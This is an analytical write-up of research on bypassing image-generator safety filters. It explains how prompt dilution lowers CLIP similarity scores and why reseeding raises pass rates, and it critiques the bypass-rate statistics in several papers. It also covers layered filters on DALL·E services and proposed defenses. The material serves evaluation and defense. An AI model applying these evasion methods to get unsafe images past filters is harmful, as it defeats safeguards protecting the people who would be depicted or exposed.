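Hand-written prompts exposed two kinds of failure in Stable Diffusion's filter. Some content wasn't on the list of blocked concepts, so the filter had nothing to compare it with. Other content was on the list, but the picture's similarity score was too low for the filter to block it. Adding concepts to the list can fix the first kind of failure but not the second, because the low scores come from the way the filter measures resemblance.

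### Content that is not on the list

Rando and colleagues generated violent scenes by asking for them in plain words. They report that the filter "does not prevent any generation of violence or gore", including violence against children. It also passed scenes of extreme suffering that involved no violence.

The paper's appendix gives only three prompts of this kind, which is weak evidence for a general claim about violence. The recovered list, which contains only sexual concepts, is better evidence.

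The list doesn't name any real people either, and the paper includes realistic pictures of public figures in absurd situations.

A filter that blocks only dogs will pass a picture of a cat because "cat" is not on its list. Its developer can add "cat" and choose a threshold. Doing the same for violence would be harder, since violent scenes can look very different. For real people it would be impractical, since the list would need an entry for everyone who might object.

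### Prompt dilution

For content on the list, Rando and colleagues used prompt dilution, which means adding detail unrelated to the blocked concept. They kept the request itself the same, whereas later prompts recast the subject in another material or artistic style.

The effect occurs because the filter uses one embedding for the whole picture. Suppose a filter blocks pictures whose similarity to "dog" exceeds 0.19, and a close-up of a spaniel scores 0.26. That score is realistic for a good match, because *Safe-CLIP* (2023) reports an average similarity of about 0.26 between captions and the pictures a modified Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them.

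Now suppose the spaniel is in a busy market. As a simplification, treat the picture's embedding as the sum of a dog vector *d* and a market vector *m*. Both have length 1, they are at right angles to each other, and the market has no similarity to the word "dog". By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum has length √2. If *c* is the embedding of "dog", also with length 1, then

$$\cos(d+m,\,c) = \frac{d \cdot c + m \cdot c}{\|d+m\|} = \frac{0.26 + 0}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.18$$

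The score is now below 0.19, so the picture passes. A person would still notice the dog at once, but adding the market has changed the embedding's direction. With *n* equally strong, unrelated components, including the dog, the score is 0.26/√*n*.

The score depends on the balance between the components. If the dog is twice as strong as the market, the score is 0.26 × 2/√5, or about 0.23, and the filter blocks the picture. The seed affects how prominent the dog is, so it can determine whether the filter blocks the picture.

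*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, instead attributes dilution's success to the extra details disturbing the prompt's embedding and so lowering the similarity score. This would be correct for a filter that compares prompts with blocked concepts, but Stable Diffusion's filter never uses the prompt, so the added words only help if the model draws what they describe.

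### Where real embeddings depart from the model

CLIP gives even unrelated pictures fairly similar embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared every pair among 5,000 captioned photographs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.47, where 0 would mean the embeddings were at right angles. The average for the captions was 0.51. Image embeddings all lie in one narrow cone and text embeddings in another, and the centres of the two cones are 0.82 apart.

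These numbers also give a rough value for the similarity between a photograph and a caption picked at random. The squared length of each centre is about equal to the average similarity within its group, so the dot product of the two centres is about (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2, or 0.15. So some of the spaniel's 0.26 is probably similarity that almost any photograph would have to almost any text. If that part is 0.15, the dog itself contributes only 0.11, and unrelated detail dilutes only the dog's contribution.

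| Equally strong components, including the dog | Score in the simple model | Score with a shared part of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.189 |

With the shared part included, getting below 0.19 takes eight components instead of two. The simple model gets the direction of the effect right but exaggerates how easily dilution works. The 0.15 is only an estimate, because Liang and colleagues worked with embeddings of 512 numbers, while the filter's have 768, and captions are longer than the one or two words of a blocked concept.

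Researchers disagree about why the two cones are separate. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the encoders' random starting weights and to a training method that preserves it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other explanations, including too little training and flaws in the training data. It also cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training, both of which showed that doing so could make the model worse at other tasks. A developer therefore can't count on removing the shared part without side effects.

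The components of a real picture also differ in strength. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP concentrates on the most prominent object and encodes the surroundings along with it. When a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated the picture, CLIP barely registered a person. A small dog beside a bus might also have little effect on the embedding, so one dominant object could dilute a picture as much as several equal ones. In the version with a shared part, the rest of the scene would have to be about 2.6 times as strong as the dog.

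Framing has a similar effect. *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) had CLIP choose between two one-word labels for a picture, one naming an object in it and the other naming the scene. CLIP chose the scene label in 63% of cases. The exceptions tended to be pictures with a large object in the foreground and little background, like the close-up of the spaniel.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) tested dilution more directly by measuring how similar pictures with different numbers of objects were to each object's label. The more objects a picture contained, the less similar it was to any one label. Beyond six to eight objects, real pictures were about as similar to the labels as pictures of random noise. A filter that relies on this similarity therefore has very little information to use in a crowded scene.

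### The one rate in the paper

Rando and colleagues give a bypass rate for only one diluted prompt, which produced explicit pictures that passed the filter "around 50% of the time". They list two more sexual prompts that worked, without rates, and don't report how many pictures the 50% is based on. If five out of ten pictures passed, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. With 50 out of 100, the range would be 40% to 60%.

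The researchers picked the prompt as an illustration, and another diluted prompt might pass far more or less often. The experiment therefore can't establish a success rate for prompt dilution in general, although *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes the figure as the approximate rate. Later studies tested more hand-written prompts.

Rando and colleagues also write that dilution "reliably" degrades the filter. A success rate of one in two is not very reliable for a single picture, but a user can rerun the prompt with a new seed. At that rate, four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

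They call their analysis "not exhaustive" because they didn't try to cover every topic that people might find offensive or dangerous. Their prompts show that certain failures exist, and the filter's structure explains them, but the paper doesn't estimate how common they are.

### The proposed remedies

Rando and colleagues suggest three ways to make dilution harder. A filter could check parts of the picture separately, developers could retrain CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or a second filter could check the prompt. They tested none of these, but later work has tried versions of all three.

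If the filter cuts the spaniel out of the market scene and checks that segment alone, the score should return to about 0.26 because the unrelated detail is gone. This works only if the software finds the right segment. It also requires a program to divide the picture and a separate run of CLIP's image encoder for each segment.

Each extra check also adds a chance of a false positive. In Stöckl's count, at most 1.76% of the pictures were false positives. If each of ten segments had a 1.76% chance of wrongly triggering the filter, independently of the others, the filter would block about 16% of harmless pictures. Real segments aren't independent and their error rate may differ, but a developer would probably have to raise the thresholds, which would let more unwanted pictures through.

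Checking segments separately also loses the relationships between objects. If a rule forbids dogs in kitchens but allows dogs and kitchens separately, the filter can't apply that rule when the dog is in one segment and the oven is in another. A developer could keep the check on the whole picture and add the segment checks.

Some detectors now check individual regions of a picture. *Mirage* (2026) describes NudeNet, which locates particular body parts, as an alternative to filters based on CLIP. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) locates unsafe regions while the model is still generating the picture, and reports that these regions are typically few and compact in pictures made from text prompts. This supports checking regions, since a single embedding of the whole picture is most likely to miss small ones.

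If CLIP were retrained so that the dog counted twice as much as an equally prominent market, the score in the simple model would rise from 0.18 to 0.23, and the filter would block the picture. The filter would still need to run the encoder only once per picture. However, someone would have to collect and label explicit images for the training, and a more sensitive encoder might react to harmless pictures that look slightly similar. Retraining would also not help with concepts left out of the training.

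Das and colleagues retrained CLIP for their filter, which compares each picture with an acceptable concept as well as an unacceptable one. This comparison should help against dilution even without retraining. Suppose the spaniel picture scores 0.26 for "a dog on a lawn" and 0.20 for "an empty lawn". In the simple model, adding an equally strong, unrelated component reduces these scores to about 0.18 and 0.14, so the picture still scores higher for the dog. Detail that resembles the acceptable concept could reverse the order, though, so the choice of that concept matters. Because the filter's low failure rates reflect both the retraining and the comparison, they are weak evidence for retraining alone.

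*Safe-CLIP* retrained CLIP to remove explicit concepts, so that an image generator that uses it to encode prompts is less likely to produce explicit pictures. This made the generated pictures only slightly worse. But an encoder that no longer represents explicit content well would presumably be a poor basis for a filter that detects it, so a developer who wants both the safer generator and the filter would need two versions of CLIP.

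Retraining might not be necessary. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, but stayed well above chance. The embedding of a crowded scene therefore still contains some information about individual objects, and a trained classifier might detect objects that a comparison with one word misses. The test used artificial scenes of simple shapes, so this may not carry over to ordinary pictures.

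A word list applied to the prompt catches a request padded with extra detail as easily as a short one, because the padding doesn't remove the word "dog". It also takes very little compute. A filter that compares one embedding of the whole prompt with the blocked concepts is less suitable, because extra words can dilute that embedding too.

Keyword filters have limited benefit even without dilution. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu and colleagues (2023) estimated that one would reduce the share of unsafe images in their study from 14.56% to 9.34%, leaving more than three-fifths of them. They also describe such filters as "not applicable" to open models, whose users can remove them.

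A stricter setting doesn't necessarily lower the bypass rate. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives each prompt a safety score and changes how the model handles prompts that score above a threshold. On one set of evasive prompts from an automated search, a more permissive threshold than the strictest one gave the lowest bypass rate, with 19% of the prompts still producing harmful images. The paper suggests that the stricter setting flagged some of these prompts unnecessarily.

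A prompt filter also can't catch a harmless prompt that produces an unwanted picture. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) addresses this by checking the prompt and the finished picture together. One example in its instructions is a prompt for a cute puppy that produced a violent scene. If the picture is unsafe, the system rewrites the prompt. Unlike an ordinary prompt filter, it doesn't save computation, because the model must generate a picture first.

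Rando and colleagues expect careful selection of the training images to work much better than any output filter. But Das and colleagues consider retraining a model on filtered data inefficient and only partly effective, and say it makes the model less useful.

### Prompts from templates and forums

Rando and colleagues looked for failures of one filter, whereas Qu and colleagues measured how often four image generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E mini, produced unsafe pictures across a large set of prompts. They counted a picture as unsafe if it was sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political.

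Their prompts came from four sources:

- posts on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum
- Lexica, a website that collects prompts and the pictures made from them
- 30 prompts that the researchers wrote from templates
- captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, as a harmless comparison

A template is a fixed sentence with a gap for the subject. For dogs, a researcher might fill the gap in "a photo of a ___" with "spaniel", "puppy" and "guide dog" in turn. Only the subject changes, so a difference in the results is more likely to come from the subject than from the wording.

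There were too many pictures to judge by hand, so Qu and colleagues labelled 800 and trained a classifier on them to judge the rest. Das and colleagues call this classifier Unsafe Diffusion. The people labelling the pictures agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier therefore judged some pictures that people would have disagreed about. A different definition of unsafe would also change the result. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a later benchmark for image safety classifiers, uses 11 categories instead of five.

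Across all models and prompts, 14.56% of the pictures were unsafe. The rate was 50.56% for the template prompts and 0.50% for the COCO captions, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many prompts come from each source and doesn't estimate the share of unsafe pictures in ordinary use.

Qu and colleagues say they removed Stable Diffusion's built-in filter when they generated their preliminary pictures, so the 14.56% is best understood as how often the models produced unsafe pictures, not as a bypass rate. In a separate comparison of detectors, the filter caught 52% of the unsafe pictures. Four of the study's five categories aren't on the filter's list, so many of the misses presumably came from gaps in the list rather than dilution.

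Templates make it easy to run the same test on several models and for other researchers to repeat it. But a test that uses templates covers only the problems their writer thought to include. Template prompts also usually have one subject and little background, and Stable Diffusion's filter handles that kind of picture best. A test of such prompts could make the filter look more effective than it is against diluted prompts.

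With free probing, the tester looks at each picture before writing the next prompt. Rando and colleagues found dilution this way, as well as the false positives for Donald Trump, which a template about nudity would probably have missed. But testers keep changing the prompts and tend to report the ones that worked, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often other prompts would get past the filter.

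Prompts collected from users avoid some of the limits of both methods, because nobody wrote them to test a filter. Schramowski assembled 4,703 prompts from real users and found that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures even for some that seemed harmless. A template that openly names the unwanted content can't reveal this problem, and a tester trying to provoke the model might not look for it.

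## What share of hand-written prompts got through

Yang and colleagues reran published hand-written prompts against Stable Diffusion's own filter, and between 24% and 41% of the attempts got through. The prompts were the examples in Rando and colleagues' paper and the template prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*. Yang and colleagues used the results as a benchmark for SneakyPrompt, their automated search program.

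### Two versions, two sets of figures

In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues ran each of Rando and colleagues' examples once and reported a bypass rate of 33.30%. They then ran each example five times and reported a re-use rate of 23.51%. The re-use rate is the bypass rate for finished prompts rerun with new seeds. A later version omits the single-run figure, gives 33.30% as the re-use rate and adds the template prompts.

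| Prompts | Measure | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from Rando and colleagues | One run each | 33.30% | Not given |
| Examples from Rando and colleagues | Re-use, five runs each | 23.51% | 33.30% |
| Templates from *Unsafe Diffusion* | Re-use, five runs each | Not tested | 41.17% |
| SneakyPrompt's prompts | One-time | 100% | 100% |
| SneakyPrompt's prompts | Re-use | 69.35% | 69.35% |

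The later version doesn't explain the change. The rates for SneakyPrompt and six other automated methods are identical in both versions, so Yang and colleagues revised only the figures for hand-written prompts. They may have run the examples again and got one-third by coincidence. Or they may have moved the old number to another column, because the later version treats hand-written prompts as suitable only for the re-use test. In that case, 33.30% would come from a single run of each prompt, although the later version describes five runs.

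Neither version gives the number of prompts. Rando and colleagues' appendix lists six, including three for violent or disturbing pictures, which the filter doesn't check for. If Yang and colleagues had run all six, those three should have passed nearly every time, making the rate about 50% or more. They probably ran only the three sexual prompts. One pass in three runs, or five in fifteen, would give the 33.3%.

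The other two figures, 23.51% and 41.17%, are harder to reconstruct. Three prompts with five runs each make 15 pictures, so three passes would give 20% and four would give 26.7%. Six prompts would make 30 pictures, which can't give 23.51% either. The 30 template prompts would make 150 pictures, where 61 passes give 40.67% and 62 give 41.33%. Yang and colleagues may have made several pictures per run or left some prompts out of the calculation. Without the counts, the two decimal places suggest more precision than the data can support, and "between a quarter and a third" is a fairer description of the result for Rando and colleagues' prompts.

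### What counts as a pass

The two versions also define the bypass rate differently. The first defines it as the number of prompts that pass the filter and keep the unwanted content, divided by the total number of queries (requests to the model). Yang and colleagues can't have calculated their own results this way, because the table gives a rate of 100%. SneakyPrompt made an average of 9.51 queries per prompt, so even if every search had succeeded, the rate would have been about 1/9.51, or 10.5%.

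In the later version, the one-time rate is the share of prompts that pass. The re-use rate is the share of repeat runs that pass, counting only prompts that have already passed once, because an attacker would discard the failures. A separate score now measures whether the pictures kept the content. SneakyPrompt's figures stayed the same, so the new wording probably describes the old calculation better.

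The definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose testers write four prompts to get a dog past a filter that blocks dogs. They run each prompt once, then five more times with new seeds, and get these invented results:

| Prompt | First run | Passes in five further runs | Passes that show a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 4 | 4 |
| B | Passed | 2 | 1 |
| C | Blocked | 1 | 1 |
| D | Blocked | 0 | 0 |

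The same results give at least five different bypass rates:

| What the testers count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Further runs that pass and show a dog | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Further runs that pass | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Prompts that pass on the first run | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Further runs that pass, for prompts A and B only | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Prompts with at least one pass in the further runs | 3 of 4 | 75% |

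Whether the picture must show the dog to count as a bypass matters especially for diluted prompts, because the added detail can keep the dog from appearing at all. A dog filter hasn't failed if it passes a picture of an empty market.

Yang and colleagues checked the content with the FID score, which measures how much two collections of images differ (lower means more alike). Sexual and other unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion scored 113.20 against a collection of real sensitive images, while pictures of cats and dogs scored 299.06. In the later version, Rando and colleagues' examples scored 204.15 and the templates scored 200.31, apparently against the same collection. Both scores are about halfway between the two reference values.

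These scores could mean that many of the pictures had lost the unwanted content, or equally that the content was still there among the streets and buildings that dilution adds. FID compares whole collections, so somebody would have to look at the individual pictures to find out how many kept the content.

### Why new seeds lower the rate

SneakyPrompt's bypass rate fell from 100% to 69.35% when Yang and colleagues reran its finished prompts. Stable Diffusion's filter checks the picture, and a new seed produces a new picture. The search stops when one picture gets through, and some of those pictures got through by luck.

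Yang and colleagues' tests of other filters support this explanation. Two filters that check only the prompt let through 100% of the re-used prompts, because they received the same text as before. Two classifiers that check the picture let through 71.52% and 69.71%. For a classifier that blocks pictures of dogs and cats, the rate fell from 99.43% to 59.25%.

The fall depends on how the tester selects the prompts. Let *p* be the chance that a particular prompt passes with a random seed. If testers run every prompt once, the expected bypass rate is the average of *p*, written E[*p*]. If they then re-run only the prompts that passed, the expected rate is

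$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

because a prompt has to pass twice to count. Suppose three dog prompts pass with chances of 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the expected rate on the first run is 40%. Among prompts that passed, the expected rate on the second run is (0.81 + 0.09 + 0)/(0.9 + 0.3 + 0), or 75%. That's lower than 100%, the rate at which the selected prompts passed the first time, but much higher than the 40% for all three prompts.

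If the testers re-run every prompt, including the failures, new seeds don't change the expected rate. So if Yang and colleagues re-ran all the examples, the fall from 33.30% to 23.51% in the first version could be chance, since a difference of that size is not unusual with so few pictures.

Selection could also explain why both figures are lower than the "around 50%" that Rando and colleagues gave for one of their prompts. They were looking for prompts that worked, and a tester who does this will tend to pick prompts that did better than usual in the first few tries.

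### The comparison with automated search

SneakyPrompt's one-time rate of 100% is three times the 33.30% in the first version for a single run of each hand-written prompt, but SneakyPrompt could make up to 60 queries per prompt. If a hand-written prompt passes a third of the time and the runs are independent, ten runs have a 98% chance of getting at least one picture through.

The comparison is partly unfair to the people, because SneakyPrompt's 100% is the success rate of a whole search and their 33.30% is that of a single attempt. But SneakyPrompt also checked that each picture resembled the original request, which makes the comparison fairer.

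The re-use rates are easier to compare because the prompts are already finished in both cases. SneakyPrompt's 69.35% is still well above 33.30% and 41.17%. However, SneakyPrompt had the advantage of finding its prompts by querying the same filter that Yang and colleagues then tested them on. The template prompts were designed to make image generators produce unsafe pictures, not to get past a filter.

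The hand-written templates also did better than three other programs that Yang and colleagues tested. These programs make small changes to a text to fool a classifier, and their re-use rates were 26.85%, 29.01% and 38.65%. Yang and colleagues describe the bypass rates of manual methods as relatively low, which is true compared with SneakyPrompt but not with these three programs.

### What gets through without an attack

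A bypass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often undisguised requests for the same content get through. Yang and colleagues approximated this baseline by having ChatGPT write 200 prompts for unsafe pictures and submitting them unaltered. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 63% of them and let 37% through.

That's slightly higher than the 33.30% for Rando and colleagues' examples. At face value, prompts that people wrote to evade the filter got through no more often than prompts that weren't meant to evade it.

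This doesn't show that dilution is useless, because the two sets of prompts ask for different things. The first version's sample of unaltered prompts includes violent and disturbing requests, which the filter isn't designed to block. If many of the 200 were like that, they would account for much of the 37%. Other prompts may have passed because Stable Diffusion didn't draw what they asked for. Rando and colleagues' sexual prompts all ask for content on the filter's list, and the filter might block nearly all of them if they were undiluted.

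*Unsafe Diffusion* could provide a second baseline, since its comparison of detectors found that the filter missed 48% of the unsafe pictures even when nobody was trying to evade it. But that figure has the same problem as the 37%, because it also includes content that isn't on the filter's list.

*Unsafe Diffusion* reports that Stable Diffusion produced unsafe pictures from the template prompts 68.89% of the time (62 of 90 pictures), presumably with the filter off. If Yang and colleagues counted only unsafe pictures as passes, their rate could hardly have exceeded 69% even with no filter, and their 41.17% would mean that the filter stopped about two-fifths of the unsafe pictures. If they counted every picture that the filter allowed, it must have blocked 59% of all the pictures, which would be surprising for a filter that covers only one of the study's five categories. The first reading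 seems more likely, but it contradicts the later version's definition, which doesn't mention content.

The 33.30% therefore shows that the filter often fails on a few particular prompts, but not how much dilution contributes to those failures. To measure that, testers would have to run each request with and without the added detail. For example, if a plain request for a spaniel gets past a dog filter with 5 of 100 seeds, and a request for the same spaniel in a busy market gets past it with 33, dilution has added 28 percentage points. If the plain request already passes with 37, dilution has added nothing. Rando and colleagues give a plain counterpart for one of their diluted prompts, but they don't report how often the plain one passed.

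### What a few examples can show

In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the hand-written examples were "too few to calculate the FID score". In the later version, they gave an FID score for these examples but didn't say whether the number of pictures had increased.

Too few examples also make the bypass rate itself uncertain. Suppose the 33.30% came from 5 passes in 15 runs. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the formula

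$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. With *p̂* = 1/3 and *n* = 15, the interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The more cautious "exact" method gives 12% to 62%. Either range includes the first version's 23.51%, the templates' 41.17%, the 37% baseline and Rando and colleagues' 50%, so this one result is compatible with all of them.

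Even these ranges are too narrow if the 15 runs came from three prompts. The formula applies to independent runs, but five runs of one prompt tend to give similar results. In the extreme case, where one prompt always passes and the other two never do, the testers have in effect observed one success in three trials, and the interval widens to 6% to 79%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. If each prompt has *m* runs and the correlation between two runs of the same prompt is *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about as much as

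$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 runs are worth 15/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5. More seeds make the estimate for each prompt more precise, but only more prompts can show whether the result applies beyond the original three.

A measured bypass rate of zero also has to be read alongside the number of runs. If the true bypass rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no passes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. No passes in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and no passes in 300 runs with up to about 1%. Yang and colleagues report 0% for the same hand-written prompts on OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which is much weaker evidence of a low true rate if it comes from 15 runs than from 300.

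The rule also applies to false positives. When Rando and colleagues replaced Donald Trump's name in their swimsuit prompt with other names, the filter blocked none of the pictures. If they made 15 pictures for each name, the filter could still block up to about 20% of such pictures for any one of those names.

Testers need about 85 independent runs to estimate a bypass rate near one third to within ten percentage points, and about 340 to estimate it to within five. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 33% from a baseline of 37%, they would need about 2,200 independent pictures in each group.

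### How one prompt's rate became a general one

Later papers don't always quote the re-run figures of 23.51% and 33.30%. In their summary of earlier attacks, Villa and colleagues cite both Rando and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, but give only "an approximate 50% success rate" for prompt dilution.

The 50% in the summary is the bypass rate that Rando and colleagues report for a single prompt. It's easy to mistake it for the rate for prompt dilution in general, because the next subsection of their paper introduces dilution as a general strategy and uses the same prompt as its example. But a reader of the summary would assume that someone had tested many diluted prompts.

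The summary also gives SneakyPrompt's success rate as 57.15%, but that figure is for DALL·E 2, which has a different filter, so it isn't directly comparable with the 50% for dilution. On Stable Diffusion's filter, SneakyPrompt's one-time rate was 100%.

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) describes the same finding by Rando and colleagues more carefully. It gives no rate and states only that Stable Diffusion with its filter "can still generate" explicit pictures from prompts with excessive wording, a claim that a few examples are enough to support.

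The newer figure of 33.30% is only a partial improvement on the 50%. It covers more than one prompt and comes from a separate team, but that team used the prompts that Rando and colleagues had chosen to print.

### What a sound bypass rate must state

For another researcher to interpret or repeat a bypass rate, the paper needs to state:

- how many prompts the testers ran, who wrote them, and whether anyone chose them because they had already worked
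- how many seeds they used per prompt, with the model version, filter version and settings
- whether a pass requires the picture to show the unwanted content, and who or what judged that
- what they divided by, including whether they left out prompts that had failed before
- how often the same requests passed without the evasive wording
- the number of passes and attempts for each prompt, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated runs of the same prompt

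A paper on a dog filter could meet these requirements with a few sentences and a table. It might report that the testers wrote 50 requests for dogs, diluted with added detail, before they saw any results, and ran each with 20 seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at its default settings. A picture would count as a pass if the filter allowed it and two people agreed that it showed a dog. The diluted requests might pass in 330 of 1,000 runs, and the same requests without the added detail in 90. The table would give the results for each request.

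A shared protocol would make results from different teams easier to compare. *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025) offers one for testing prompt and image filters. It reports the attack success rate along with other measures, including F1, which combines the share of unsafe items that a filter catches with the share of blocked items that are unsafe. A filter that blocked every picture would have a bypass rate of zero, but its F1 score would be poor if most of the pictures were harmless.

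## Why hosted services are harder to test by hand

Yang and colleagues tried hand-written prompts on DALL·E 2, a hosted service, and none got through. On Stable Diffusion, 33% to 41% of runs with prompts from the same sources had passed the filter. Their automated search, SneakyPrompt, had a bypass rate of 57.15% on DALL·E 2 and needed an average of 24.49 queries per prompt.

### What a result of zero shows

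Yang and colleagues don't report how many hand-written prompts they sent to DALL·E 2. If they made only 15 attempts and all of them failed, the true bypass rate could still be up to about 20%, by the rule of three.

The prompts were also unlikely to work because nobody had written them for this filter. DALL·E 2 appears to have checked the prompt, and diluted prompts still name the unwanted content. Villa and colleagues collected 25 words that DALL·E 2 refused outright, including the names of political leaders and words from Stable Diffusion's recovered list.

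SneakyPrompt, by contrast, could revise each prompt based on DALL·E 2's response to the previous one. The three other programs from the Stable Diffusion comparison did about as badly as the hand-written prompts, with bypass rates of 0%, 0% and 1%. The hand-written prompts' 0% rate is therefore poor evidence that people are worse than programs at bypassing the filter. A fairer test would give a person about 24 queries to revise each prompt.

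Yang and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they conclude that the manual approaches "are only applicable to offline text-to-image models". Villa and colleagues later sent DALL·E 2 a sample of 84 prompts based on the same published collections and on SneakyPrompt's, and it accepted 58 of them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 84 prompts were translations and Villa and colleagues counted any returned image as an acceptance, whatever it showed. Still, the 58 acceptances make it unlikely that DALL·E 2 could block every hand-written prompt, and testers did get hand-written prompts past hosted services in 2026.

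### What the tester can see

On a hosted service, a tester often has to guess why a prompt passed or failed. Suppose a service has a rule against pictures of dogs:

| What the tester gets | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| A refusal | A check blocked the prompt, or a check blocked the finished picture |
| An error message | A check blocked the picture, the service had a technical fault, or the tester sent too many requests |
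| A picture of an empty park | The service removed the dog from the prompt, or the model failed to draw it |
| A picture of a dog | Every check missed it, or the rule allows this kind of picture |

Villa and colleagues encountered three kinds of refusal when they used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT: a content policy notice, a message about "issues" with generating the image, and a request to slow down. They suspect the message about issues meant that a filter had blocked the finished image. A user would probably take it for a technical fault, and a tester who did the same would fail to count a successful block. DALL·E 3's API gave only generic error messages.

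### Several filters in a row

Stable Diffusion's package had one filter, whereas Villa and colleagues inferred that DALL·E 3 had up to four checks:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt and may refuse to do so.
2. A text filter checks the rewritten prompt.
3. Another filter may compare the prompt's embedding with those of blocked concepts.
4. An image filter checks the finished picture.

DALL·E 2 lacked the language model but otherwise seemed to have the same arrangement. Villa and colleagues have evidence for the order of the checks, but their account of how each one works is partly a guess based on their experiments, earlier papers and OpenAI's limited descriptions.

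On a hosted service, a prompt has to pass every check. If it passes two independent checks with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, it gets through with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. Pass rates of 40% and 30% give a combined rate of 12%, but so do 20% and 60%. An outsider can measure only the combined rate, so they can't tell which check needs improvement.

The developer can measure each check separately. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company ran prompts designed to produce prohibited images and had an AI grader judge the results, using the consensus of ten judgements for each image. It then measured how many of the prohibited images each layer would have caught:

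| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode lets the model reason and use tools before it makes the picture.

The prompt check and the image check complemented each other well. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the prohibited images and the image check missed 12.7%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed 22.8% × 12.7%, or 2.9%, slightly below the actual 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.0%, compared with an actual 12.5%. The second check would have added much less protection if both had tended to miss the same images.

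These results also show how much the bypass rate depends on information that outsiders lack. The filters missed 27 images, which is 3.9% of the prohibited images but only 0.9% of all the images. An outsider could calculate the 0.9% by dividing the number of prohibited images they received by their total attempts. To calculate the 3.9%, they would also need to know how many prohibited images the filters blocked, and the service never shows blocked images to users.

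### Rewritten prompts

A language model rewrites the user's prompt as a description, which DALL·E 3 then draws. In one of Villa and colleagues' examples, a request for a fluffy cat became a long description that added big eyes, a bushy tail, a sunny window ledge, house plants and a light blue curtain. OpenAI introduced this step partly because detailed descriptions give better pictures, but it also affects safety, since the language model can leave out what the user asked for.

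To measure this, Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate tool that gives a text a score from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector and compared its length before and after rewriting. If *M*ₒ is the vector for the original prompt and *M*ᵣ the one for the rewritten prompt, the change is

$$\frac{\|M_r\| - \|M_o\|}{\|M_o\|} \times 100\%$$

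With only two categories, a prompt might score (0.6, 0.8) before rewriting and (0.15, 0.2) afterwards. The vector's length falls from 1 to 0.25, a change of −75%. Its direction stays the same, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1. The rewritten prompt has the same theme but is much milder.

DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the English prompts that Villa and colleagues tried, but it rewrote them before generating images. The rewriting reduced the prompts' harm scores by an average of 64%, with a median reduction of 84%, so many of the accepted prompts no longer described what the tester had requested. A study that counts every returned picture as a bypass would overstate the failure rate of a service that rewrites prompts.

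Prompt rewriting also makes it harder to test the effect of wording. A tester might add one detail to a prompt to see whether it changes the outcome, but the language model may drop that detail or add others. DALL·E 3's API returned the rewritten prompt, so a tester could check for such changes, but ChatGPT didn't display it.

OpenAI's newer image models also turn some prohibited requests into harmless pictures. In tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 22.0% of the images in standard mode were prohibited before filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn prohibited requests into safe ones.

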